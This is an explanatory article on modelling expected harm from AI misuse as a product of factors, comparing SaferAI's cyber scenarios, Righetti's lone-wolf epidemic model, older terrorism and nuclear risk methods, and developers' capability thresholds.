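# Estimating expected harm from AI misuse as a chain of factors

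## The chain from attacker to expected harm

AI misuse means using an AI model to do harm deliberately, such as to break into a company's computers or plan a biological attack. The companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities. Some tests are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Others are uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help.

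Both kinds of test measure ability, but not the harm that results from it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts from this gap. If a study finds that an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to do the laboratory work behind a biological attack, how much more likely does a major epidemic become?

The study alone cannot settle the question, because almost none of those graduates would ever attack anyone. Of the few who might, some would give up and others would fail at a later stage, and a successful attack might kill ten people or a million. To estimate harm in deaths or dollars from the test result, an analyst has to put numbers on these possibilities too. One way is to use a factor chain, a model that expresses expected harm as a product of factors, each estimated separately.

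### The formula and its units

Take one scenario, meaning one type of attacker using one type of attack on one type of target. The chain for it is:

H = N × a × p × h

The actor pool, N, is the number of people or groups who might carry out the attack. The attempt rate, a, is the number of attempts per actor per year. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so it has no unit. Harm per success, h, is the average harm from one successful attack, in dollars or deaths. When these factors are multiplied, the actors, attempts and successes cancel, which leaves expected harm, H, in dollars or deaths per year. Checking the units by hand can catch errors such as entering attempts per campaign instead of attempts per year, which gives a wrong total that looks normal.

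*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses these same four factors. Three would be enough, since N × a is the number of attacks launched in a year, but the paper separates actors from attempts because AI can affect each differently. AI can make an attack attractive to people who would not otherwise have tried one, and it can let existing attackers work faster.

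Expected harm here means the statistical average of harm per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill a million people, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, even though almost every year would have no deaths from it and the rare exception would have a million.

### A toy case

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each try a certain kind of computer intrusion twice a year. One attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1m. That makes 200 attempts and 10 successes a year, so expected harm is $10m a year.

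This is the baseline, the chain's value without the AI in question. Once the groups get a capable model, each factor rises somewhat.

| Factor | Unit | Baseline | AI multiplies it by | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor pool (N) | actors | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
| Attempt rate (a) | attempts per actor per year | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Success probability (p) | none | 5% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Harm per success (h) | dollars per success | $1m | 1.1 | $1.1m |
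| Expected harm (H) | dollars per year | $10m | 3.17 | $31.7m |

Expected harm has more than tripled, rising by 217%, although no single row looks alarming. The largest change is in the success probability, where attackers now fail 92% of the time instead of 95%. The total grows so much because each increase applies to a quantity that the others have already enlarged. Adding the percentage rises (20, 50, 60 and 10) would give an increase of only 140% and a total of $24m.

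*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls the combined change in actors and attempts "volume uplift" and the change in success probability "efficacy uplift", both measured as ratios to the baseline. In the toy case, volume uplift is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 and efficacy uplift is 1.6. The remaining factor of 1.1 is the increase in harm per successful attack.

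It is awkward to divide the increase in expected harm among the factors in dollars. Changing the factors one at a time adds $2m, $5m, $6m and $1m, or $14m in total, but changing them all together adds $21.7m. The remaining $7.7m comes from the factors' combined effect and can't be assigned to any one of them. Murray and colleagues use logarithms instead, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. For the actor pool, this is ln 1.2 / ln 3.168, or 16%. Attempts account for 35%, success probability for 41% and harm per success for 8%, so the shares add up to 100%.

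So a laboratory that tested only whether its model helps intrusions succeed would have measured the largest contributor but missed more than half of the increase.

### Difference or ratio

Uplift is the change that AI causes relative to the baseline. With a subscript 0 for the world without the AI and 1 for the world with it, an analyst can report it in two ways:

- as a difference, H₁ − H₀, which is $21.7m a year in the toy case
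- as a ratio, H₁ / H₀, which is 3.17

The difference is the figure to use for weighing the harm against something else. If a safeguard (a measure by the developer that keeps the model from helping attackers) cost $5m a year and removed the whole uplift, it would save $21.7m, far more than it cost. If the loss from each success were ten times smaller, the ratio would still be 3.17, but the difference would fall to $2.2m and the safeguard would cost more than it saved. Differences, unlike ratios, can also be added across separate scenarios.

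Ratios are better for comparing the effect of AI on scenarios of very different size, and they are more reliable when the baseline is uncertain. For example, nobody knows exactly how many criminal groups there are. If the true number is 300 rather than 100, and AI still raises it by a fifth, then the difference above is too small by a factor of three, but the ratio is still correct. However, a ratio doesn't show scale. A tenfold rise in a negligible harm may matter less than a 5% rise in an enormous one. And if the baseline is zero because nobody could cause the harm before, the ratio is undefined. A ratio should therefore be reported with its baseline. Righetti gives both the levels and the change: about 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI abilities he considers and 14,000 with them, an increase of 12,000.

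The distinction matters just as much within a single factor, where percentages can cause confusion. The 10% in Righetti's question is a difference of ten percentage points. In his model, the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work rises from about 1% to about 11%, and this elevenfold ratio carries through the multiplication. Adding the same ten points to a baseline of 50% would multiply the factor by only 1.2. Probabilities also have a ceiling, so a step that already succeeds nine times in ten has almost no room for uplift, however good the model. In their cyber work, Murray and colleagues do not ask their experts for an AI-assisted value where the baseline is above 85%.

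The estimated increase in harm depends on what "without AI" means. Murray and colleagues set their cyber baseline in a world where attackers make no significant use of AI, and took most of the statistics for it from the years before many attackers had adopted AI. That baseline suits an estimate of how AI as a whole has affected crime. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs a baseline that already includes its competitors' models and its own earlier ones. If those had already raised expected harm in the toy case from $10m to $25m, the new model would account for only $6.7m of the full $21.7m increase. Neither baseline is correct in general, but an estimate that does not name its baseline is close to useless.

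### Where the form comes from

Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size is an old method. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, traces a three-factor version to nineteenth-century flood forecasting on the Thames. Terrorism analysts call the factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Henry Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined them precisely in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), when American officials disagreed about how to divide security grants among cities and often meant different things by "risk". Threat is the probability that a specific attack on a specific target occurs in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack causes damage, given that it occurs. Consequence is the expected damage, given that the attack causes any. The product of the three is the expected damage from that attack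 over that period.

The terms closely match those of the misuse chain. Vulnerability corresponds to success probability, consequence to harm per success, and threat to N × a, except that threat is a probability and N × a is a count of attempts. A probability works for an attack that may happen once in a generation, but the toy case has 200 attempts a year, so the probability of at least one is practically 1. If attempts doubled, the count would double while the probability stayed practically 1.

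RAND also pointed out that each term has its own kind of remedy: intelligence work and pursuit of the attackers for threat, better detection and hardened targets for vulnerability, and emergency preparation for consequence. This is a good part of the formula's appeal, but its use for calculation has critics. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), for example, accepts the three factors as a way to break down risk but objects to simply multiplying them for terrorism, where they influence one another.

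Nuclear engineers also came to treat risk as a chain of factors. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, the first US regulator of nuclear power, at first relied on "deterministic" design. Designers listed the accidents they judged credible, such as a loss of outside power, and built in protection against each. They left out meteor strikes, which they considered possible but not credible. They did not calculate how likely any of these events were. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric proposed examining each link in the chain of small failures that leads to a disaster and then combining the results, but within eight months the company found that it could not get realistic probabilities. The first full attempt to succeed was WASH-1400, published in 1975 after three years' work. Analysts who use the method, now called probabilistic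 risk assessment, estimate what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that an outside review praised the method but criticized some of the calculations and a summary that played down their uncertainty, and that the regulator disowned the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in 1979. It involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Breaking the risk into parts had identified the right weak points even though the totals were unreliable, and something similar may well hold for AI misuse.

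### Capability thresholds

AI developers' approach has mostly resembled the older, deterministic engineering. They name a dangerous ability in advance and commit to certain protections once a model has it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of Anthropic's policy matched capability levels to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a table of thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The protections against it include automatic filters on the model's conversations and a continuing search for ways around them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows the same pattern. The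 company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

This scheme, in its pure form, doesn't involve estimating harm. Practice has begun to shift. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required Risk Reports that assess the "overall level of risk", and Anthropic (2026) describes them on its policy page as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the thresholds are still defined by what a model is able to do.

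Capability thresholds have several advantages. A developer can test for an ability before release, but cannot observe in a laboratory how many people would misuse it. A threshold also ties a finding to an action agreed beforehand, when there was less commercial pressure to explain the finding away. And it works to some extent even when every other factor in the chain is unknown.

A threshold does not measure how large a risk is. Murray and colleagues object that a developer who never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. A threshold can also miss a large increase in expected harm. In the toy case, expected harm tripled when the success probability rose by three percentage points, a change that a tester might reasonably judge to be below any threshold.

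The chain is better for comparing harm with benefit, one safeguard with another, or AI with dangers that other industries already measure. It also helps two experts whose totals differ tenfold find out which factor they disagree about. Its predictions can be checked against recorded losses. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model of this kind predicts ten times the damage and the yearly loss figures do not change, that is strong evidence against the model. But the chain requires a lot of guesswork, and the same group, having put dollar figures on nine kinds of cyberattack, advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

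The two approaches can be combined, with a chain helping to decide where a threshold belongs. Suppose a regulator would tolerate at most $25m a year in expected harm from the toy scenario. With AI, the other three factors multiply to 120 × 3 × $1.1m = $396m, so the success probability can be at most 25/396, or about 6.3%. The natural place for the threshold is the test result that experts associate with a 6.3% success rate. A critic who thinks the threshold is in the wrong place can say which of the other three numbers to change.

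## Choosing the scenario and dividing it into factors

The toy case was simple because all 100 groups did the same thing to the same kind of victim. "Cyber risk" and "biological risk" each cover very different attackers and attacks, and a single chain gives wrong answers when it mixes them. Suppose that in one year criminals attempt invoice fraud 1,000 times, and 10% of attempts succeed, causing $20,000 of harm each. Hostile states also try to sabotage a power grid 10 times that year, each time with a 1% chance of causing $1bn of damage. Expected harm is $2m from the fraud and $100m from the sabotage.

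An analyst who puts both groups into one chain might multiply the 1,010 attempts by the average success rate per attempt (9.9%) and the average amount at stake per attempt ($9.9m). The result, about $990m, is nearly ten times too high because it applies the fraudsters' success rate to the saboteurs' damage. Averaging the harm over successes instead of attempts would correct the total, but the analyst would first have to work out the two chains separately. AI may also help one group a lot and the other hardly at all, so a single uplift figure would describe neither.

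Biology has the same problem. Righetti lists attackers ranging from one person with $10,000 to a state-backed team with $10bn, and routes to harm that include deliberate release, accidents and threats.

### Fixing the attacker, the target and the attack

Righetti deals with this variety by choosing one narrow scenario, an epidemic that a "lone wolf" starts deliberately. He defines a lone wolf as one to five people not acting under the direction of a terrorist organisation or a state, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The first definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to build weapons of mass destruction, because more than five of its members worked on them. Righetti chose epidemics because they could kill more people than most other attacks, and lone wolves because they are among the least able attackers today, so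 AI could help them the most. His result is therefore closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI than to an estimate of the total.

Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at SaferAI, built nine cyber scenarios for broader coverage. Besides attacker, target and type of attack, they considered the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence, but these two mostly follow from the first three. Even so, their initial lists allow 560 combinations.

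To describe attackers, SaferAI used a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024), which has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The scale rates operations rather than people, so SaferAI defines an OC3 attacker as one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

| Level | Attacker | Scenarios that SaferAI modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email |
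| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion; stealing logins to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with several months and up to $1m | Overloading a company's online services; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a smaller power network; sabotage of a large one |
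| OC5 | A top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker |

SaferAI reduced the combinations to nine with four rules, and consulted four cybersecurity experts along the way:

- prefer attacks that have been common in the past
- remove unrealistic combinations, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure
- keep only scenarios where AI should give noticeable help
- remove near-duplicates

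The two ransomware scenarios against companies differ mainly in the size of the target, as do the two scenarios against power networks. Each pair is meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

SaferAI kept only scenarios where it expected AI to help, so the average uplift across the nine probably overstates the uplift for cybercrime as a whole. Removing unrealistic combinations may have the opposite effect. Amateurs generally can't attack a power network today, but a model that enabled them to would add a risk that none of the nine scenarios includes.

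Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours historically common attacks. Experts had suggested newer ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but Murray and colleagues thought these would be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That period ends in December 2026, so the list is due for review.

SaferAI also left out psychological harm and loss of life, and measured everything in dollars. Adding up the nine totals would not give global cyber risk, because the scenarios are narrow and some may overlap. For example, a criminal who steals logins does little damage before selling them, so SaferAI's chain for that scenario includes the buyer's later ransomware attack. A separate chain for the buyer could count the same loss again.

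### Two ways to divide a scenario

SaferAI uses the four factors N, a, p and h, and then splits the success probability into steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, spreading through the network and taking data out. Righetti's model has six factors:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered. O is the share of those who would also manage it in the real world, where they have to acquire materials and avoid detection. R is the share who would actually try in a given year. E is the probability that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. (A summary table in Righetti's report describes O as the share who would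 be "caught or stopped", but the formula needs the opposite, the share who get through.)

| | Murray and colleagues | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Groups that carry out this type of attack (N) | Everyone with the education and money (A), times the share who would try that year (R) |
| Attempts | Attempts per group per year (a) | No separate factor |
| Success | Up to 14 attack steps (p) | Laboratory (L) × operations (O) × escalation (E) |
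| Harm | Dollars per success (h) | Deaths per epidemic (D) |

The two models differ mainly in where they start. Ransomware groups leave behind victims, payments and court cases, so an analyst can at least guess how many groups there are. Nobody can count the lone wolves who are planning epidemics, so Righetti starts with people with degrees, whom official statistics do cover, and narrows that group down. His A is more than 200 million people, nearly all of them harmless, so using it as N would be a serious mistake.

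"Attempt" also means different things in different models. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, an attempt begins when the group tries to break into a target it has already selected. Righetti counts someone as trying after roughly a month of work. A 10% success rate would therefore mean something different in each model, so an analyst has to check the definition before using a number from one in the other.

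### Combining the steps

Once an analyst has split success into steps, how to combine their probabilities depends on how the steps relate. Murray and colleagues use three rules. Under AND, the attacker needs every step, so the probabilities multiply. Under OR, any one step is enough and the attacker can try them all, so the attack fails only if every step fails. Under CHOICE, any one step is enough but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would reveal the attack.

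Suppose step X has a 30% chance of success, step Y has a 20% chance, and success in one does not affect the other.

- AND: 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%
- OR: 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%
- CHOICE: if attackers pick X 60% of the time, (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 26%

The rule also determines how much AI matters. Suppose a model doubles the chance of Y to 40% and leaves X alone.

| Rule | Before | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
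| AND | 6% | 12% | 2.0 |
| OR | 44% | 58% | 1.3 |
| CHOICE (X picked 60% of the time) | 26% | 34% | 1.3 |

Doubling the chance that one step succeeds doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds only if the attacker needs that step. Under OR and CHOICE, many attacks would have succeeded through X anyway.

Real scenarios mix the AND and OR rules. If X and Y are two ways into a network, with a 30% and a 20% chance of success, the attacker has a 44% chance of getting in. If the attacker must then pass one more step with a 50% chance, the overall chance of success is 44% × 50% = 22%. Working out each complete route first (15% and 10%) and then combining them with OR gives 23.5%, which is wrong because it treats the last step as if the attacker had two independent tries at it. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps once.

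They also leave out routes that nobody thought of. A third route with a 5% chance of success would raise the 44% to about 47%. The omission makes success look less likely than it is, by an unknown amount.

### Common errors

An analyst can easily count the same obstacle twice. Suppose detection stops half of all attacks, and the analyst adds an "avoids detection" step at 50%. If the experts who estimated the other steps had already lowered their figures because attackers get caught during them, the chain halves expected harm twice. It also exaggerates the effect of AI. If AI raises the chance of avoiding detection from 50% to 75%, expected harm should rise by a factor of 1.5, but the chain counts the increase twice and gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

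An analyst can spot this by writing down what would make each factor fail and looking for the same reason in two places. Murray and colleagues did so for ransomware against small companies and kept 11 of the 14 tactics. They dropped evading defences because the other steps already reflected it, and stealing logins because it overlapped with gaining higher access rights. They dropped keeping a long-term foothold because a fast attacker can do without one, not because of overlap. Righetti estimates how long would-be attackers persevere but uses the estimate only to inform L, since multiplying by it again would double-count those who give up.

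Confusing campaigns with single attacks can cause much larger errors. Suppose a criminal runs five email campaigns a year, each with 2,000 messages, and one message in 1,000 leads to a break-in. That is 10 break-ins a year. The chance that a whole campaign produces at least one break-in is 86%, and an analyst who multiplies this by the 10,000 messages gets more than 8,600 break-ins. An analyst can spot this kind of error when an estimate implies more attempts or successes per attacker than any real attacker could manage. SaferAI found a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each person SaferAI thought was involved. The count probably included every scan or email.

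SaferAI solves this by counting only single attacks and setting the probability of the campaign's preparatory steps to 100%, because no attack begins without them. Any improvement that AI brings to the preparation must then be counted in the later steps, or the chain will omit it.

Another error is to treat partial success as failure. An analyst can catch it by checking whether any outcome counted as a failure would still do damage. In SaferAI's ransomware chain, the attackers must both steal the victim's data and lock its computers, so an attack that does only one counts as a failure. Yet the group writes in its notes that attackers who fail to collect data would be "left with just encryption", which can still be expensive for the victim.

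Suppose that of 100 attacks, 10 succeed fully and cost $1m each, while 20 succeed partly and cost $200,000 each. The true harm is $14m, but an all-or-nothing chain counts only the full successes and gives $10m. If AI turns 10 of the partial successes into full ones, the true harm rises 57% to $22m, while the chain's estimate doubles. A better chain would give each outcome its own probability and harm. Righetti's threshold has the same problem, because an outbreak that killed 5,000 people would not count as an epidemic and would add nothing to his total.

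A new kind of attack causes a different problem. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, the actor pool and the attempt rate are both zero at baseline, and multiplying them by an uplift ratio still gives zero, however capable the model. Entering a tiny baseline instead only hides the problem. For the same number of attempts with AI, a baseline of one attempt in 1,000 years gives a ratio ten times as large as one attempt in 100 years, and no data can show which baseline is right. When the ratio is this sensitive to an unobservable number, the analyst can instead estimate the number of attempts with AI directly and report the difference from the baseline. Murray and colleagues point out that this is harder than judging how an existing attack would change.

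### How fine the division should be

An analyst can keep splitting a scenario into smaller factors almost indefinitely. SaferAI decided against mapping every route through one typical company's network because no single network is typical, data at that level are sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. Even its simpler ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. SaferAI says that estimating one scenario this way takes eight weeks and costs $10,000.

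Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert can estimate each part and every way that AI might help has its own place. They stop earlier if good data exist for the step as a whole, or if nobody knows which method the attacker would use, as with state hackers. Smaller steps are easier to match to a test and make it easier to see where attackers are most likely to fail. But each split leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for. Small errors also build up when they are in the same direction. If the true chance of success at each of ten steps is 85% and experts say 90%, the estimate for the whole chain is 35% instead of 20%.

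One critic, in an online discussion with SaferAI's researchers, argued that it would be better to describe the AI model to experts in detail and ask them directly to estimate the yearly damage. Experts could then account for effects the chain leaves out, such as more criminals trying an attack that becomes very profitable, or companies spending more on defence as losses grow. The critic thought these effects could change the total far more than better estimates of individual steps would. He wanted experts to explain their reasoning, using explicit models if they liked, but opposed letting a fixed formula produce the answer.

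SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. They also cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down led to better estimates. They added that a single total does not show where the risk comes from, and that experts who give one may have quite different scenarios in mind.

The critic was not persuaded by the point about agreement. He said that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about the model, and the organisers' choice of model hides that disagreement. The reply about different scenarios is also weaker than it looks, because SaferAI's own paper makes the opposite point, that experts may imagine different mechanisms for a narrow step and that asking about the overall outcome avoids this. Both problems are plausible, and SaferAI has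 not tested which is worse.

The researchers acknowledged that they do not know whether the gain from narrower questions remains after the factors are multiplied, or whether the old studies apply to this kind of model. They agreed that their chain treats the factors as independent and does not show how attackers and defenders react to each other, which they called probably its biggest drawback. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the chain, but have so far lacked the time and money.

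Righetti did something close to this. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his report and gave their own values for the factors and overall judgements. Their median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year with the AI abilities he considers, compared with his 14,000. These figures are close for such an uncertain question, but the reviewers had already seen his, which may have pulled theirs towards it.

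The critic probably has the better argument about the size of the total, at least in cybercrime, where attackers and defenders adapt quickly. The chain is more useful for finding out why two estimates differ. If the chain gives $30m and experts who haven't seen that figure say $300m, averaging the two would hide the reason for the gap. It is better to ask the experts what they had in mind and check whether the chain includes it.

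## Estimating actors, attempts and harm from evidence outside AI testing

A test can show whether a model helps people through a step of an attack, which is evidence about the success probability. The other three factors depend on events outside the test. An uplift trial can't show how many people would attack, since its participants attempt the task only because researchers asked them to. A benchmark score doesn't measure what a company loses when its computers stop working.

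Testers have to make assumptions about attackers, since a test that suits amateurs would not suit a state's best team. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave these assumptions unstated or unsupported by evidence, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including skill, money and time. This would clarify which attackers a test result applies to, but an analyst would still have to find out how many of them exist.

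### Counting ransomware groups

Ransomware leaves more evidence than most crimes, because victims report losses and the gangs list their victims online. SaferAI wanted to know how many groups fit one of its scenarios, in which about ten professionals break into a company with $10m to $50m in yearly revenue, steal its data and lock its computers. Such groups are usually "affiliates", which carry out attacks using software from a ransomware operator and give the operator about 20% of the ransom.

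LockBit, one of the largest operators, had 193 affiliates at its height. SaferAI assumed that the three largest operators have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, for a total of 700, and then narrowed that number down.

| Who is left | Share kept | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight operators | – | 700 | Assumption, guided by LockBit's figure |
| Groups of about ten professionals | About a third | 200 | Assumption |
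| Groups attacking companies of this size | 40% | 80 | Data on the size of victims |
| Groups that both steal data and lock computers | 40% | 32 | Data, but sources conflict |
| Groups that get in the way the scenario describes | 29% | About 10 | Survey of how attacks began |

The first two rows have the weakest support. SaferAI's sources suggest that about 80 operators exist, but the count covers only eight. If the other 72 had five affiliates each, they would add 360 affiliates to the count. But an affiliate that works for two operators is counted twice. The data also don't show what share of affiliates are ten-person groups.

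For the fourth row, SaferAI found five sources that measure different things. In three of them, 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft. In another, 41% involved a second form of extortion, and in the last, criminals stole data in 30% of the attacks that locked computers. SaferAI chose the 41% as the most usable. A share of 90% would have given 21 groups instead of 10.

The last three shares also describe attacks rather than groups. If 29% of attacks begin in a certain way, every group may use that method in 29% of its attacks. The 10 groups are then better understood as the equivalent of 10 groups working full time on this scenario. The multiplication still works, as long as the attempt rate counts all of a group's attacks in a year.

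Murray and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40 groups. They set three of the shares at 10%, 25% and 20% for the low end, and at 50%, 50% and 70% for the high end. All three shares are unlikely to be low at once, which makes the range too wide, but keeping the 700 fixed makes it too narrow.

### How often each group attacks

SaferAI estimated a group's attempts per year in three ways.

One estimate of the number of attempts is based on working time, since neither money nor a shortage of victims seems to limit these groups. SaferAI guessed that half of attempts fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten. The average is 4.25 days, which SaferAI rounded up to five. If six of a group's ten members work on attacks, the group has time for six attempts a week. SaferAI thought ten people could not manage so many and halved the figure, to about 150 a year.

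Another way to estimate the number of attempts is to start from known successes. LockBit had about 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three a year for each affiliate, and US court cases against two affiliates suggest four to six a year each. SaferAI settled on three or four a year per person. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each person makes about 35 attempts a year, and a group of ten makes about 350.

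The last method estimates how many attempts a group must make to keep going. SaferAI supposed that a group needs one paid ransom a month. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, the group must make 12 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 400 attempts a year.

SaferAI chose 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to the estimate based on working time. At that rate, ten groups would make 2,000 attempts a year. None of the three estimates uses a count of failed attempts, because SaferAI could not find a usable one.

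The estimate of 350 could overstate attempts tenfold because it treats LockBit's figure as successes per person and then multiplies by ten. The figure is successes per affiliate, and in SaferAI's scenario an affiliate is a whole group. Other data suggest a smaller error. Gangs claim 600 to 800 successful attacks a month worldwide, or 10 to 14 a year for each of the 700 affiliates. At a 10% success rate, each affiliate would make 100 to 140 attempts a year, close to the figure from working time. If there are more than 700 affiliates, the number of attempts per affiliate would be lower.

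Two of the estimates also depend on the success probability. SaferAI used 10% here but later arrived at 6.4%, which would raise its estimate of 350 attempts to about 550, above the top of its range. An analyst who lowers the success probability without also raising the number of attempts estimated from it will predict fewer successful attacks than the records show.

As a check, SaferAI compared its figures with criminals' income. The figures imply that a group collects about $2.1m a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member. If all of the roughly 3,000 people SaferAI believes work as affiliates earned that much, ransoms would total about $600m a year, compared with recorded payments of $813m in 2024. The rough match is encouraging, but it only tests the product of attempts, success and ransoms, so an error in one could offset an error in another. It also does not test the narrowing from 700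 affiliates to 10 groups.

### How many people would try to start an epidemic

For epidemics, Righetti starts from three groups of people who could afford an attempt: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology (about 150,000 worldwide), those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (20 million), and others (200 million).

Righetti's estimate for people with doctorates shows how he gets these numbers. About 2,600 Americans a year earn a relevant one. He multiplies this by 16 years, rather than the roughly 45 that the working-age population spans, because fewer people took such degrees in the past and older training is less relevant. He then assumes that 60% have enough money and multiplies by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with other estimates. His range is 40,000 to 400,000.

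The share who would try is much harder to estimate. Righetti estimates that each year 0.3 per million doctorate holders would try, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million of everyone else. The first two rates could be ten times higher or lower. Across the whole of each group, the three rates imply about one attempt every 22 years by a doctorate holder, 0.6 a year by science graduates and 2 a year by everyone else, though people without training would rarely succeed.

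He gives doctorate holders the highest rate because they are more likely to know that such an attack is possible and to expect it to work. Four of his reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with other rare crimes. The rates below use person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year).

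| Comparison | Person-years per case | Cases per million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates pursuing biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 100 million | 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 400 million | 0.0025 |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 66 million | 0.015 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 3 million | 0.3 |

Righetti's main text gives 0.1 for the assassination plots because it divides all 32 plots by 400 million person-years. His appendix gives 400 million person-years for each plot. That fits the population, because 175 million adults over about 75 years make 13 billion person-years, or about 400 million per plot.

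With that correction, his rate for science graduates is higher than three of the four comparisons. It is twice the rate of public mass shootings, although he believes epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than those shootings. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since he counts a month of effort as an attempt, while the shootings all took place. But his appendix gives a rate of one person in a billion a year, or 0.001 per million, which is thirty times lower than the rate in his main table. Using the appendix's rate would reduce expected deaths from that group by the same factor.

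Surveyed experts and forecasters gave much higher estimates, about 10 per million for doctorate holders and 0.1 per million for people without that expertise. Righetti treats these as upper limits because some answers, such as one person in a thousand, seemed absurd to him. For science graduates, plausible methods give estimates from 0.001 to 0.1 per million, a hundredfold range.

### Unrecorded attempts and waves of attacks

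Public records leave out many attempts. Police may stop a plot without publicising it, and a plotter who gives up may never be noticed. For one poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the US this century, or 0.3 a year, while some experts he spoke to thought that more than ten people a year intend to use it. No public evidence shows that the same thirtyfold gap applies to epidemic terrorism, but if it did, it would be enough to raise the rate in his appendix to the one in his main table.

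Attacks also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. An estimate based on a long quiet period can therefore be too low. If attempts average 0.1 a year in nine years out of ten and 2 a year in the tenth, the long-run average is 0.29 a year, almost three times the rate in the quiet years. News coverage or a successful attack could start a wave, but such effects are hard to predict. COVID-19, for instance, did not seem to make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

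### How AI could change the number of attacks

AI can bring in new attackers and save existing ones time, but only if they adopt it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that adoption depends on whether a tool cuts costs, lets attackers reach many more victims, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences. Testing a model's capabilities does not settle any of these questions.

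Saving time on one task may not lead to many more attacks. In SaferAI's calculation, an attempt takes a ten-person group about five person-days. If AI halves the time for a task that takes one of those days, the group can make 11% more attempts. Halving all five days would double the attempts it has time for, but SaferAI had already set the group's rate below what its time allows because ten people can manage only so many attacks.

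Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money, may be an early example. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could easily write such messages, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI found no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that had given away web addresses. The work of writing messages may never have limited the number of attacks. Criminals may also have been slow to adopt AI, and figures from 2023 are no guide to the effects of the far more capable models of 2026.

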